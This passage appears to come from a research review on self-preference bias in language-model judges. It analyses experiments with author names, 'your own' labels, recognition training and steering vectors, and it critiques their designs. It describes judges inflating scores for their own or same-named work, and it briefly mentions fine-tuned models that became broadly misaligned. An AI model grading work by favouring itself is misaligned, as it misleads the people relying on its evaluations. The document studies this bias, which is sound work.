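When the experimenter asked the judges afterwards who had submitted the code, they answered correctly 99.8% of the time, but this does not show that they treated the name as true or had any information about the model. A separate check tested whether the judges recognized each model's name and could identify its developer. A model's reputation can affect a judge only if the judge recognizes the name, and the judges' training data were too old to cover models released in 2025 and 2026, including the judges themselves.

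The experiment suggests dividing the effect of a name into three parts:

change in score = effect of any name + this name's reputation with this judge + own-name bonus

An invented name estimates the first part. The other two are the judge's opinion of the named family's work and its bonus for its own name. Comparing judges would separate these if every judge had the same opinion of each name, because that opinion would raise or lower all their scores alike. But the code-review judges had different opinions. Each judge also has only one family of its own, so its opinion of that family's work and its bonus for its own name always occur together, and adding more names or programs would not separate them.

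### Changing the judge's identity

One solution is to keep the names the same and change which model the judge is told it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, could do this because some models do not reliably identify themselves when used through an API. When asked which version of Claude they were, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered "Claude 2.0". A judge may therefore fail to identify a text labeled with its true name as its own.

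In one task, GPT-4o had to write either "GPT" or "Claude" after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Without a stated identity, it favored "GPT" in 51% of its choices, about what chance would produce. That share rose to 91% when it was told that it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.4% when it was told that it was Claude. The pattern also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, which could not have had a reputation.

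Lehr and colleagues also asked for ratings of a medical chatbot's safety on a seven-point scale. The description said that the chatbot ran on either GPT or Gemini:

| GPT-4o's stated identity | GPT-powered chatbot | Gemini-powered chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 | +0.15 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 | −0.55 |

Let r be GPT's reputation advantage over Gemini, and s the bonus for the product that matches the stated identity. Then r + s = 0.15 and r − s = −0.55, which gives s = 0.35 and r = −0.20. GPT-4o favored the product that matched the identity it was told it had, even though it otherwise rated the Gemini product slightly higher.

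In 20 of 24 such comparisons of job candidates, security software and chatbots, the judges significantly favored the option that matched their stated identity. Telling the judges to be neutral changed little. But the names in these descriptions referred to a product's component or a model that a candidate had praised, not to the author of a text.

### Judging choices instead of prose

Another solution is to use a label that says "your own" without naming any model. Songeun Chae and colleagues did this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, after removing all model-written prose from the comparison.

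Ten models received a pool of 200 fixed sentences, each describing an event, style, character or setting for a story. A model had to choose the 20 most useful for writing a single story. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 selections in total. Nobody wrote the stories, so the judges assessed only the selections. Because every model chose from the same sentences, the wording of a selection could not reveal which model had made it.

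It could still do so through the choices themselves. A simple classifier guessed which model had made each selection by looking at the five other selections most similar to it. It was right for 152 of the 300 selections (50.7%), compared with 10% by chance. It identified every selection by GPT-5.5 but only three of the 30 by Mistral Large 3. The experiment did not test whether the judges could identify their own selections.

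In the blind experiment, the same ten models rated every selection three times on a seven-point scale. They rated originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether the result would be a story worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, scoring its own selections 1.09 points higher, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower.

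These gaps could come from quality, since Kimi's selections also scored well with nearly every other judge. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that also estimates how much scores vary between groups:

score = β₀ + β × (1 if the judge made the selection) + judge + selector + selection + chance

As in Żatuchin's analysis, the first two group terms adjust for generous judges and strong selectors. The selection term accounts for repeated ratings of the same selection. β then measures the extra score that judges give their own selections.

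### How two judges change the blind result

With all ten judges, β was +0.181 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.23. It fell to +0.003 when the researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. They attribute the effect's disappearance to controls for selection quality and judge severity, but it also depends on excluding those two judges.

With ten judges, the controls hardly change the estimate. Every judge rated every model's selections, so the judge and selector terms cancel, as in Żatuchin's complete tables. The coefficient is then the average of the ten raw gaps between own and other scores, or 0.182.

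The excluded judges used very little of the scale, with at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every quality. Their own raw gaps were close to zero, so it may seem odd that removing them lowers β. The reason is that other judges thought poorly of their selections. The remaining eight judges scored their own selections an average of 0.23 points above those of the other nine models. But once the two excluded models' selections are out of the comparison, the eight scored their own almost exactly level with the rest. For both figures to hold, they must have scored the two models' selections about one point lower than the others:

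2/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.23

The regression assumes that all judges respond equally to quality, so it predicts that Llama and Mistral will mark down their own weak selections. But both models gave nearly everything similar scores, and the regression counts the missing penalty as self-preference.

This is a good reason to exclude them, but the same assumption could distort the results for the other eight if some respond more strongly to quality than others. As a check, the researchers kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them. The average remained +0.181, but its confidence interval widened to between −0.08 and +0.44, which is compatible with either no average self-preference or a fairly large one. Self-preference varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so some may favor their own selections while others mark them down.

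### Four combinations of source and label

For the labelled experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally in the blind experiment. The averages had to be within 0.25 points of each other, and each of the four ratings within one point. This gave 40 pairs for each judge.

The judge then rated one selection at a time. The prompt called it either "your own selection" or the selection of "another language model". Each selection appeared under both labels, so every combination of true source and label occurred:

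| Selection made by | "Your own" | "Another language model" | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |
| Effect of true source | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

The label therefore has a main effect of about 0.43 points, and the true source has almost none. The interaction (last cell) is also close to zero, so judges showed no sign of telling true labels from false ones.

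All ten judges scored selections higher under "your own" than under "another language model". Compared with their blind scores, six judges scored higher under "your own" and lower under "another language model". The only clear change for Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a rise under "your own", and for GPT-5.5 it was a fall under "another language model". Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels. On average, "your own" raised scores by about 0.15 points and "another language model" lowered them by about 0.28.

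About two-thirds of the label effect is therefore a penalty for work attributed to another model. Part of that penalty may come from the words "language model", since "AI" labels can also lower ratings compared with human labels. "Your own selection" is a less direct reminder that a machine made the choice. A label such as "someone else's selection" would help separate a penalty for machines from a penalty for others.

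### What the matching removes

The effect of the true source was almost zero, but the matching would tend to produce that result even if judges favored their own selections. Suppose a judge adds a bonus b to anything it has chosen, because of some feature of the choice. Let q be the score that a selection would receive without the bonus. Two selections match when

q(own) + b = q(other)

If b is 0.5, a judge's own selection worth 4.5 gets a blind score of 5.0 and is paired with another model's selection worth 5.0. In the labelled experiment, the judge again adds 0.5 to its own selection, so the two scores are equal again. The table then shows no effect of true source, even though the judge favors its own selections by half a point.

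Chae and colleagues reasonably treat the near-zero source effect as a check that the matching worked, but it is not separate evidence that the true source has no influence. The only separate evidence comes from the blind experiment, which depends on two judges.

The null result counts against one kind of blind self-preference. If the bonus came from a guess about authorship and the label replaced that guess, the judge's own selection would lose its 0.5 points and score below its partner under both labels. The true source would then have an effect of −0.5, but no such drop appeared. So either the judges had little self-preference of this kind on average, or the labels did not override it.

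The label effect does not depend on the matching, because each selection appears under both labels and is compared with itself. To test the effect of the true source, the researchers could have matched selections on the average blind scores of the other nine judges. This would not hide any bonus a judge gives its own selections.

They repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals by the ten models, after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten them all in a common style. The label "your own" raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12, which a simple bonus for one's own work would not do. The true source again had almost no effect, but the researchers had again matched the proposals on the judge's blind scores.

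### Comparisons without that matching

Two other experiments avoid this problem, and in both the true source matters more than the name. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models ranked answers to 200 medical questions with and without the writers' names. Without names, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.24 positions higher than other judges did, and with true names the difference was 1.15.

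Every judge saw the same name on the same answer, so the effect of any reputation they all shared would cancel out in this comparison. The names therefore don't seem to have made judges favor their own work more, and may have made them favor it slightly less. But the test used no false names, so it cannot show how a judge would respond to its own name on a rival's answer.

Popov also added names to the texts behind the earlier self-preference estimates. The own-name effect is how much higher a judge scored its family's text under its own family's name than under a rival's:

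| Judge | Effect of true source, no author name | Effect of own family's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |

The scale runs from 0 to 10, and Sonnet's name effect could be chance. A name in a filename is also a weaker signal than a sentence telling the judge that the work is its own. Still, the difference from the story selections makes sense, because the true source of prose can affect a judge in many ways, including through style and quality. When the sentences are fixed, the source can affect the judge only through the choice of content, so the lack of an effect for selections is little evidence about prose.

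"Your own" labels do not always make a model favor a text either. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model outright that work was its own had very little effect on its ratings. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of the same model debate by answering a question, seeing another copy's answer and then answering again. When the two answers differed and were labeled "self" and "peer", Qwen2.5 32B was 61 percentage points more likely to adopt the peer's answer than to keep its own on a set of exam questions. The gap fell to 2 points without the labels. The task may explain the difference from the story experiment, since a debate invites a model to reconsider its answer.

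### The missing human author

The experiments by Chae and colleagues compare a judge's own work with that of other models, so they cannot show how either would fare against human work. A judge that marks down text labeled "another language model" might mark down text labeled "a person" just as much, which would mean it penalizes all outsiders. Or it might prefer "a person" even to "your own", which would mean it penalizes machines but partly exempts itself.

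Popov found a hint of the second pattern in GPT-6.1 Sol. The scores it gave were an average of 0.11 points higher when a person's name replaced a model's, compared with 0.02 points higher when its own family's name replaced a rival's. To compare these effects directly, an experimenter could have people make selections from the same 200 sentences and add the label "a person's selection". Each judge would rate selections from all three sources under all three labels and with no label.

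## Changing a model's ability to recognise its own writing

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models prefer their own texts because they recognize them as their own. Correlations between recognition and preference, such as those found by Pombal and colleagues and in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, cannot show that recognition causes the preference, because a judge may claim to have written the answers it already thinks are better.

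A stronger test is to change how well a model recognizes its own writing and check whether its preferences change too. Experimenters have done this by training models and by editing their internal activity.

### Training on 500 articles

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries run to three or four short lines. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model also summarized each article. In separate prompts, the researchers showed each model its own summary next to another and asked which one it wrote and which one it preferred. The model answered each question with "1" or "2". Its recognition and preference scores are the probabilities it gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation.

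Before training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while the other two models scored close to 0.5. All three distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones. The researchers also collected 900 human judgments of pairs of machine summaries. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama's 63% of the time, a smaller advantage than GPT-4 gave its own summaries. The answer swap by Roytburg and colleagues later raised doubts about this comparison, because GPT-4 favored other models' inferior summaries over its own inferior ones.

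The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each to pick out its own summaries. They used 500 articles from one collection for training, and tested the models on the other 500 articles in that collection and on the second collection. In separate runs, they trained the same models on control tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5.

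| Trained to pick | Trained on | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary | XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Its own summary | CNN/DailyMail | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The longer summary | CNN/DailyMail | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | CNN/DailyMail | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

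Recognition and preference rose together, even on the collection the model had not trained on. Across all the trained models, the relationship between the two scores was nearly linear.

Panickssery and colleagues report recognition accuracy above 90% for both trained models, but Llama 2's average scores after full training were 0.45 to 0.79. Some of its figures also conflict. After one round of vowel training, Llama 2 reversed 98% of its preferences on CNN/DailyMail when the order of the summaries changed. A reversed pair cannot average more than 0.75, because one of its two probabilities is below 0.5, yet the paper reports an average of 0.90. The evidence for a linear relationship therefore comes mainly from GPT-3.5.

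### Why the straight line is weak evidence

The models trained on control tasks showed the same linear relationship between recognising their own writing and preferring it as the others. Panickssery and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning did not itself create the relationship. But training GPT-3.5 to pick longer summaries, a task unrelated to authorship, cut its recognition score on CNN/DailyMail from 0.48 to 0.17 and its preference score from 0.43 to 0.19.

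A simple explanation is that the model kept answering the question it was trained on. The prompts about length, authorship and preference all show two summaries and require "1" or "2" as the answer. If a trained model picks the longer summary whichever prompt it gets, its recognition and preference scores will be equal, and plotting the two scores for a set of such models will give a straight line. The two scores were never more than 0.10 apart for trained versions of GPT-3.5, except those trained to answer "1" or at random. Training on authorship may have had the same effect, teaching the model to pick its own summary even when prompted for a preference.

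Training also made the models more confident in their pairwise answers. Because both scores are probabilities, extra confidence can raise them without changing any choice. For example, if a model gives its own text a probability of 0.60 and training triples the log-odds, the probability rises to 0.77. But the share of XSUM pairs in which GPT-3.5 preferred its own summary, whichever summary came first, also rose from 30% to 85%, which confidence alone cannot explain.

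If recognizing a particular summary makes a model prefer it, its recognition and preference scores should be related across examples. The researchers measured this with *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 when two scores rank all the examples in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, τ was 0.41 before training, 0.69 after two training examples and 0.74 after training on 500 articles. Most of this increase came before most of the improvement in recognition. For Llama 2 on the same articles, τ fell from 0.73 to 0.58. These figures do not refute the hypothesis, since a model could come to recognize more of its texts without the relationship becoming stronger. Panickssery and colleagues apply their causal claim to a model's overall ability rather than to single texts, and they say their experiments cannot fully validate it.

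The researchers also considered the reverse explanation, that a model claims its own summaries because they are better. Judges did not generally prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries, which scored 0.46 on average, to those of the original models. This suggests that training did not improve the models' writing, but a model could still use quality as a clue when deciding which summary is its own.

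Some of the training may have taught GPT-3.5 to detect machine text in general. In tests that presented one summary at a time, training on XSUM raised its recognition score from 0.58 to 0.78 against human summaries, but only from 0.50 to 0.52 against GPT-4's summaries.

### Telling the model who wrote each summary

Panickssery and colleagues also tested the hypothesis without training, by adding a source name, either correct or swapped, after each summary. The table shows each model's preference for its own summary.

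| Articles | Judge | True labels | Swapped labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.32 | −0.41 |
| XSUM | GPT-3.5 | 0.61 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| XSUM | Llama 2 | 0.82 | 0.83 | +0.01 |
| CNN/DailyMail | GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| CNN/DailyMail | GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Llama 2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Swapping the author labels on XSUM summaries made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switch to the summary labelled with their own name. The swap made little difference on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 did not respond to it on either dataset. A label gives the judge the information that recognition would provide, so GPT-4's large shift on XSUM shows that this information can change a preference, but not that GPT-4 identifies the author when there is no label. The reputations of the named models may also have influenced the judges, as they seem to have done in the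 blog-post and code-review experiments.

### How well models recognize themselves

Recognition cannot explain much self-preference if models rarely recognize their own text. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each then classified every text as its own or not. In a second task, the models picked the author from a list of all ten.

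In the second task, accuracy was between 10% and 11%, about the same as chance. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves. In their written reasoning, several models associated good writing with GPT and Claude, so the guesses partly reflected reputation.

In the yes-or-no task, average accuracy was 82.1% for short texts and 72.3% for long ones. Bai and colleagues compare these figures with 90%, the score of a model that always answers "no", since each model wrote only 10% of the texts. But a model can score below 90% and still have some ability to recognise its own writing. If it claims 60% of its own texts and 30% of the others, it is twice as likely to claim a text it wrote as one it didn't, yet its accuracy is only 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 70% = 69%. A model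 may also be unwilling to claim authorship. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning gave uncertainty as the reason for not claiming a text.

Bai and colleagues conclude that recognition is not the main reason for self-preference. Their results make it less likely that explicit recognition plays a large role, but a model may respond differently to its own text without being able to name the author. For example, *From Simulation to Enaction* reports that models were more certain of their predictions after reading their own text. This effect grew with model size and was almost absent before chat training.

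St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that how well models recognise their own writing depends heavily on the test. They gave 21 models summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and code. When the models compared two texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified their own at least about 80% of the time in every category. When the models judged one text at a time, most scored much closer to chance.

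The models also tended to identify the better text as their own. They often recognized their own writing when the other writer was weaker, but did worse than chance when the other writer was stronger. In pairs, a model's rate of preferring its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in its recognition accuracy, depending on the kind of text. A regression estimated that the models would average about 60% accuracy on pairs and 54% on single texts against a writer with an equal rating on Arena, a site where people vote on model answers. Quality therefore does not seem to explain all recognition, but equally rated models can still write texts that differ in quality or length.

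### Training newer models

St. Amand and colleagues then repeated the training with Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 30B. They trained each model on a small set of its own texts and other models' texts. The models usually became better at recognising their own writing in formats and categories that the training had not covered. When asked which of two texts was better, they also chose their own more often, with a median increase of 25 percentage points.

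Those questions were again close to the training prompts, so the researchers also used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions. Each judge ranked its own answers among those of other models. After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places and Qwen by 0.45. Training on single texts had smaller effects, of 0.14 places for GPT-OSS and 0.37 for Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B moved its own answers down in five of seven training conditions, although it chose them more often in the pairwise test.

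The strongest evidence comes from training a model to identify another model's writing as its own. After GPT-OSS was trained to do this with Qwen's text, it ranked Qwen's AlpacaEval answers 1.14 places higher than before. Qwen, trained the same way on text by a larger GPT-OSS model, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. General practice at telling styles apart would not explain why each judge came to favor the model whose text it had learned to identify as its own.

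However, the training rewarded GPT-OSS for choosing Qwen's text as well as for calling that text its own. The learned tendency to choose Qwen's text could have carried over to the ranking task, especially since the effects were largest after the training that most resembled judging. An experimenter could test this by training a second copy of GPT-OSS on the same pairs and correct answers, but asking "Which text is by author A?" instead of "Which text is yours?" If both copies then favored Qwen's text equally, the effect would not require the model to claim authorship.

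Recognition training can also change unrelated behavior. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that had begun to misbehave broadly after training on narrow material, such as bad medical advice or unpopular artistic tastes. They trained GPT-4.1 and two open models to pick their own news summaries over Claude's. For a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the artistic tastes, the recognition training lowered an average misalignment score from 0.49 to no more than 0.08. Training on general knowledge or on correct financial or medical advice had a similar effect.

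Tagade and colleagues also trained models on pairs with randomly assigned "correct" authors, and this made the misbehavior worse. They did not study preference for a model's own text, but their results show why a change in preference after recognition training need not come from recognition. The training may have changed the model's general behavior.

### How a steering vector works

Editing a model's internal activity is more targeted than retraining it. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called an *activation*. A *steering vector* is a direction in this space that experimenters associate with a behavior:

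v = average activation with the behavior − average activation without it
steered activation = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α pushes the model away from the behavior.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) when a model claimed to have written a text and (1, 1) when it denied it. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length one. Steering with α = 4 would add four times this direction, turning an activation of (1, 1) into (5, 1). Experimenters can also remove the direction, which would turn (3, 1) into (0, 1). If the behavior then weakens, it probably depended on that direction.

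The averages may differ in ways other than the intended behavior. If the texts a model claims as its own are also longer or more cheerful, the vector can also represent length or cheerfulness.

### Steering claims of authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, built such a vector for authorship. (This is Nina Panickssery, not Arjun Panickssery, who led the summary study.) When shown one of its own texts paired with a human one, the Llama model could tell which was its own in all four datasets. It also seemed able to tell its texts from other models' texts, but most of that ability disappeared when the researchers cut all the texts to the same length. Perplexity was only weakly related to the model's answers.

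The vector is the average difference in Llama's activations across 290 pairs of human and model texts for which Llama had correctly identified both authors, minus the part associated with answering "A" or "B", "yes" or "no", or using words such as "I" and "he". At certain layers and strengths, adding the vector made Llama claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made Llama deny writing any. Removing the vector's direction from Llama's activations reduced the share of texts it claimed from about 50% to below 30%.

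The vector could have produced these results by changing the model's answer directly, rather than changing how the model reads the text. To test this, the researchers also tried adding the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, a method they call "coloring". When Llama compared two texts, coloring one of them could change which text it identified as its own.

Adding the vector did not make Llama more likely to say yes in an unrelated task about names, though subtracting it had a modest effect there. Besides authorship, the vector may partly represent how much a text sounds like a chatbot. The texts that matched it best were cheerful and conversational, while those that matched it least were unpleasant or technical.

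Ackerman and Panickssery showed that they could control whether Llama claimed to have written a text, but they did not measure which texts it preferred. A direct extension would be to apply their vector to one of two texts as Llama reads them, then ask it which is better. If Llama chose that text more often, the experimenter would still need to check whether the vector had made the text seem more like Llama's own or just more pleasant.

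### Steering preference

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, steered a model's preference for its own writing rather than its ability to recognise it. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own XSUM summaries with GPT-3.5's, either without labels or with labels identifying which summary was its own. Three other models supplied the gold judgment by majority vote.

The researchers built some vectors by averaging, using cases in which the judge's choice was biased and cases in which it wasn't. They built others by *optimization*, where a program adjusts the vector until the desired answer becomes more probable. The table shows how many of the judge's original votes each vector changed. A good correction would change the votes in the first column of percentages and leave the others alone.

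| Method | Labels shown | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Yes | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaging | No | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimization | Yes | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimization | No | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The two vectors built by averaging changed nearly all the undeserved votes, but they also changed most of the deserved ones. These results are not far from those of a judge that always chose GPT-3.5, which would change all the undeserved and deserved votes and none of the correct votes for GPT-3.5. The vectors seem to have pushed the judge toward the other summary more than they improved its judgment. The unlabeled optimized vector preserved more of the deserved votes, but it reversed half of the judge's correct votes for GPT-3.5.

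Fine-tuning on the gold judgments changed fewer of the undeserved votes (49%), but it also changed only 11% of the deserved votes and 8% of the correct votes for GPT-3.5.

The gold judgments are also least reliable in the cases that the researchers classed as undeserved self-preference. Human reviewers agreed with only 43.8% of the gold judgments in those cases, compared with 80.2% overall. Because there were only two summaries to choose from, reviewers who disagreed with the gold judgment in those cases agreed with Llama, so many of the votes that steering "corrected" may have been reasonable.

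Barzdukas and colleagues did not measure recognition. Their vectors worked without labels but came from differences in preference, which could reflect quality, style or the position of the answer. So neither steering study shows that changing recognition changes preference. An experimenter could test for a link between the two by applying the authorship vector while the judge states a preference, and the preference vector while it identifies its own text.

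### When the same model plays different characters

Changing the prompt can change which texts a model identifies as its own, without any retraining or editing of its activations. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B summarize 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The same model, both in its default assistant role and as each character, then judged whether it had written the summaries.

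The assistant claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with an average probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05, although the same model had written both. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. What counts as a model's "own" text in such a test therefore depends on the role it is playing.

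The assistant almost never claimed human summaries or famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, as its own. Famous passages are very predictable to the model, so predictability alone does not make it claim a text. But the assistant was less likely to claim a character's summary when it predicted the words with much less certainty than the character did.

These results are correlations, and they concern claims of authorship rather than preferences. An experimenter could ask the pirate and the assistant which of two summaries is better, but changing the character can also change the preferred style, so the pirate might prefer pirate talk no matter who wrote it.

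### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test has to change recognition while leaving the judge's other abilities and tastes as they were. The "author A" control would help because both groups would learn to distinguish the same texts, and only one would learn to call some of them its own. The effect of claiming authorship is then

(preference after − before, "yours" training) − (preference after − before, "author A" training)

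The experimenter would have to confirm that recognition rose more in the first group, since a model might work out that it is author A. Another group should learn to claim someone else's text, as in the work by St. Amand and colleagues, so that the experiment can both raise and lower the judge's recognition of its own text. Each training question should cover a single text, and the preference test should use a different kind of answer, such as a score, so that the model is less likely to just repeat its training.

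The judged texts should stay the same throughout and should include pairs with a gold judgment. If training makes the judge worse at choosing between two other authors, a rise in self-preference may come from poorer judgment. The experimenter should also recalculate the perplexity of every text after training, because training can make a model's own style more predictable to it. Under the familiarity hypothesis, this would strengthen self-preference even without recognition.

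Human text is needed to tell recognition of the judge's own writing from recognition of machine writing. Panickssery and colleagues included human summaries, but the scores behind their straight line combine them with other models' summaries. St. Amand and colleagues trained and tested only with machine text. Three comparisons would separate the main explanations:

| Comparison | If training makes the judge favor its own text | If training makes it favor all machine text | If training only makes it more confident |
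|---|---|---|---|
| Its own text or another model's | Own share rises | Little change | Moves further from 50% |
| Its own text or a person's | Own share rises | Machine share rises | Moves further from 50% |
| Another model's text or a person's | Little change | Machine share rises | Moves further from 50% |

The last column applies to preferences measured as probabilities. Recording each choice as well would show whether the judge chose a different text or only gave the same choice a higher probability.
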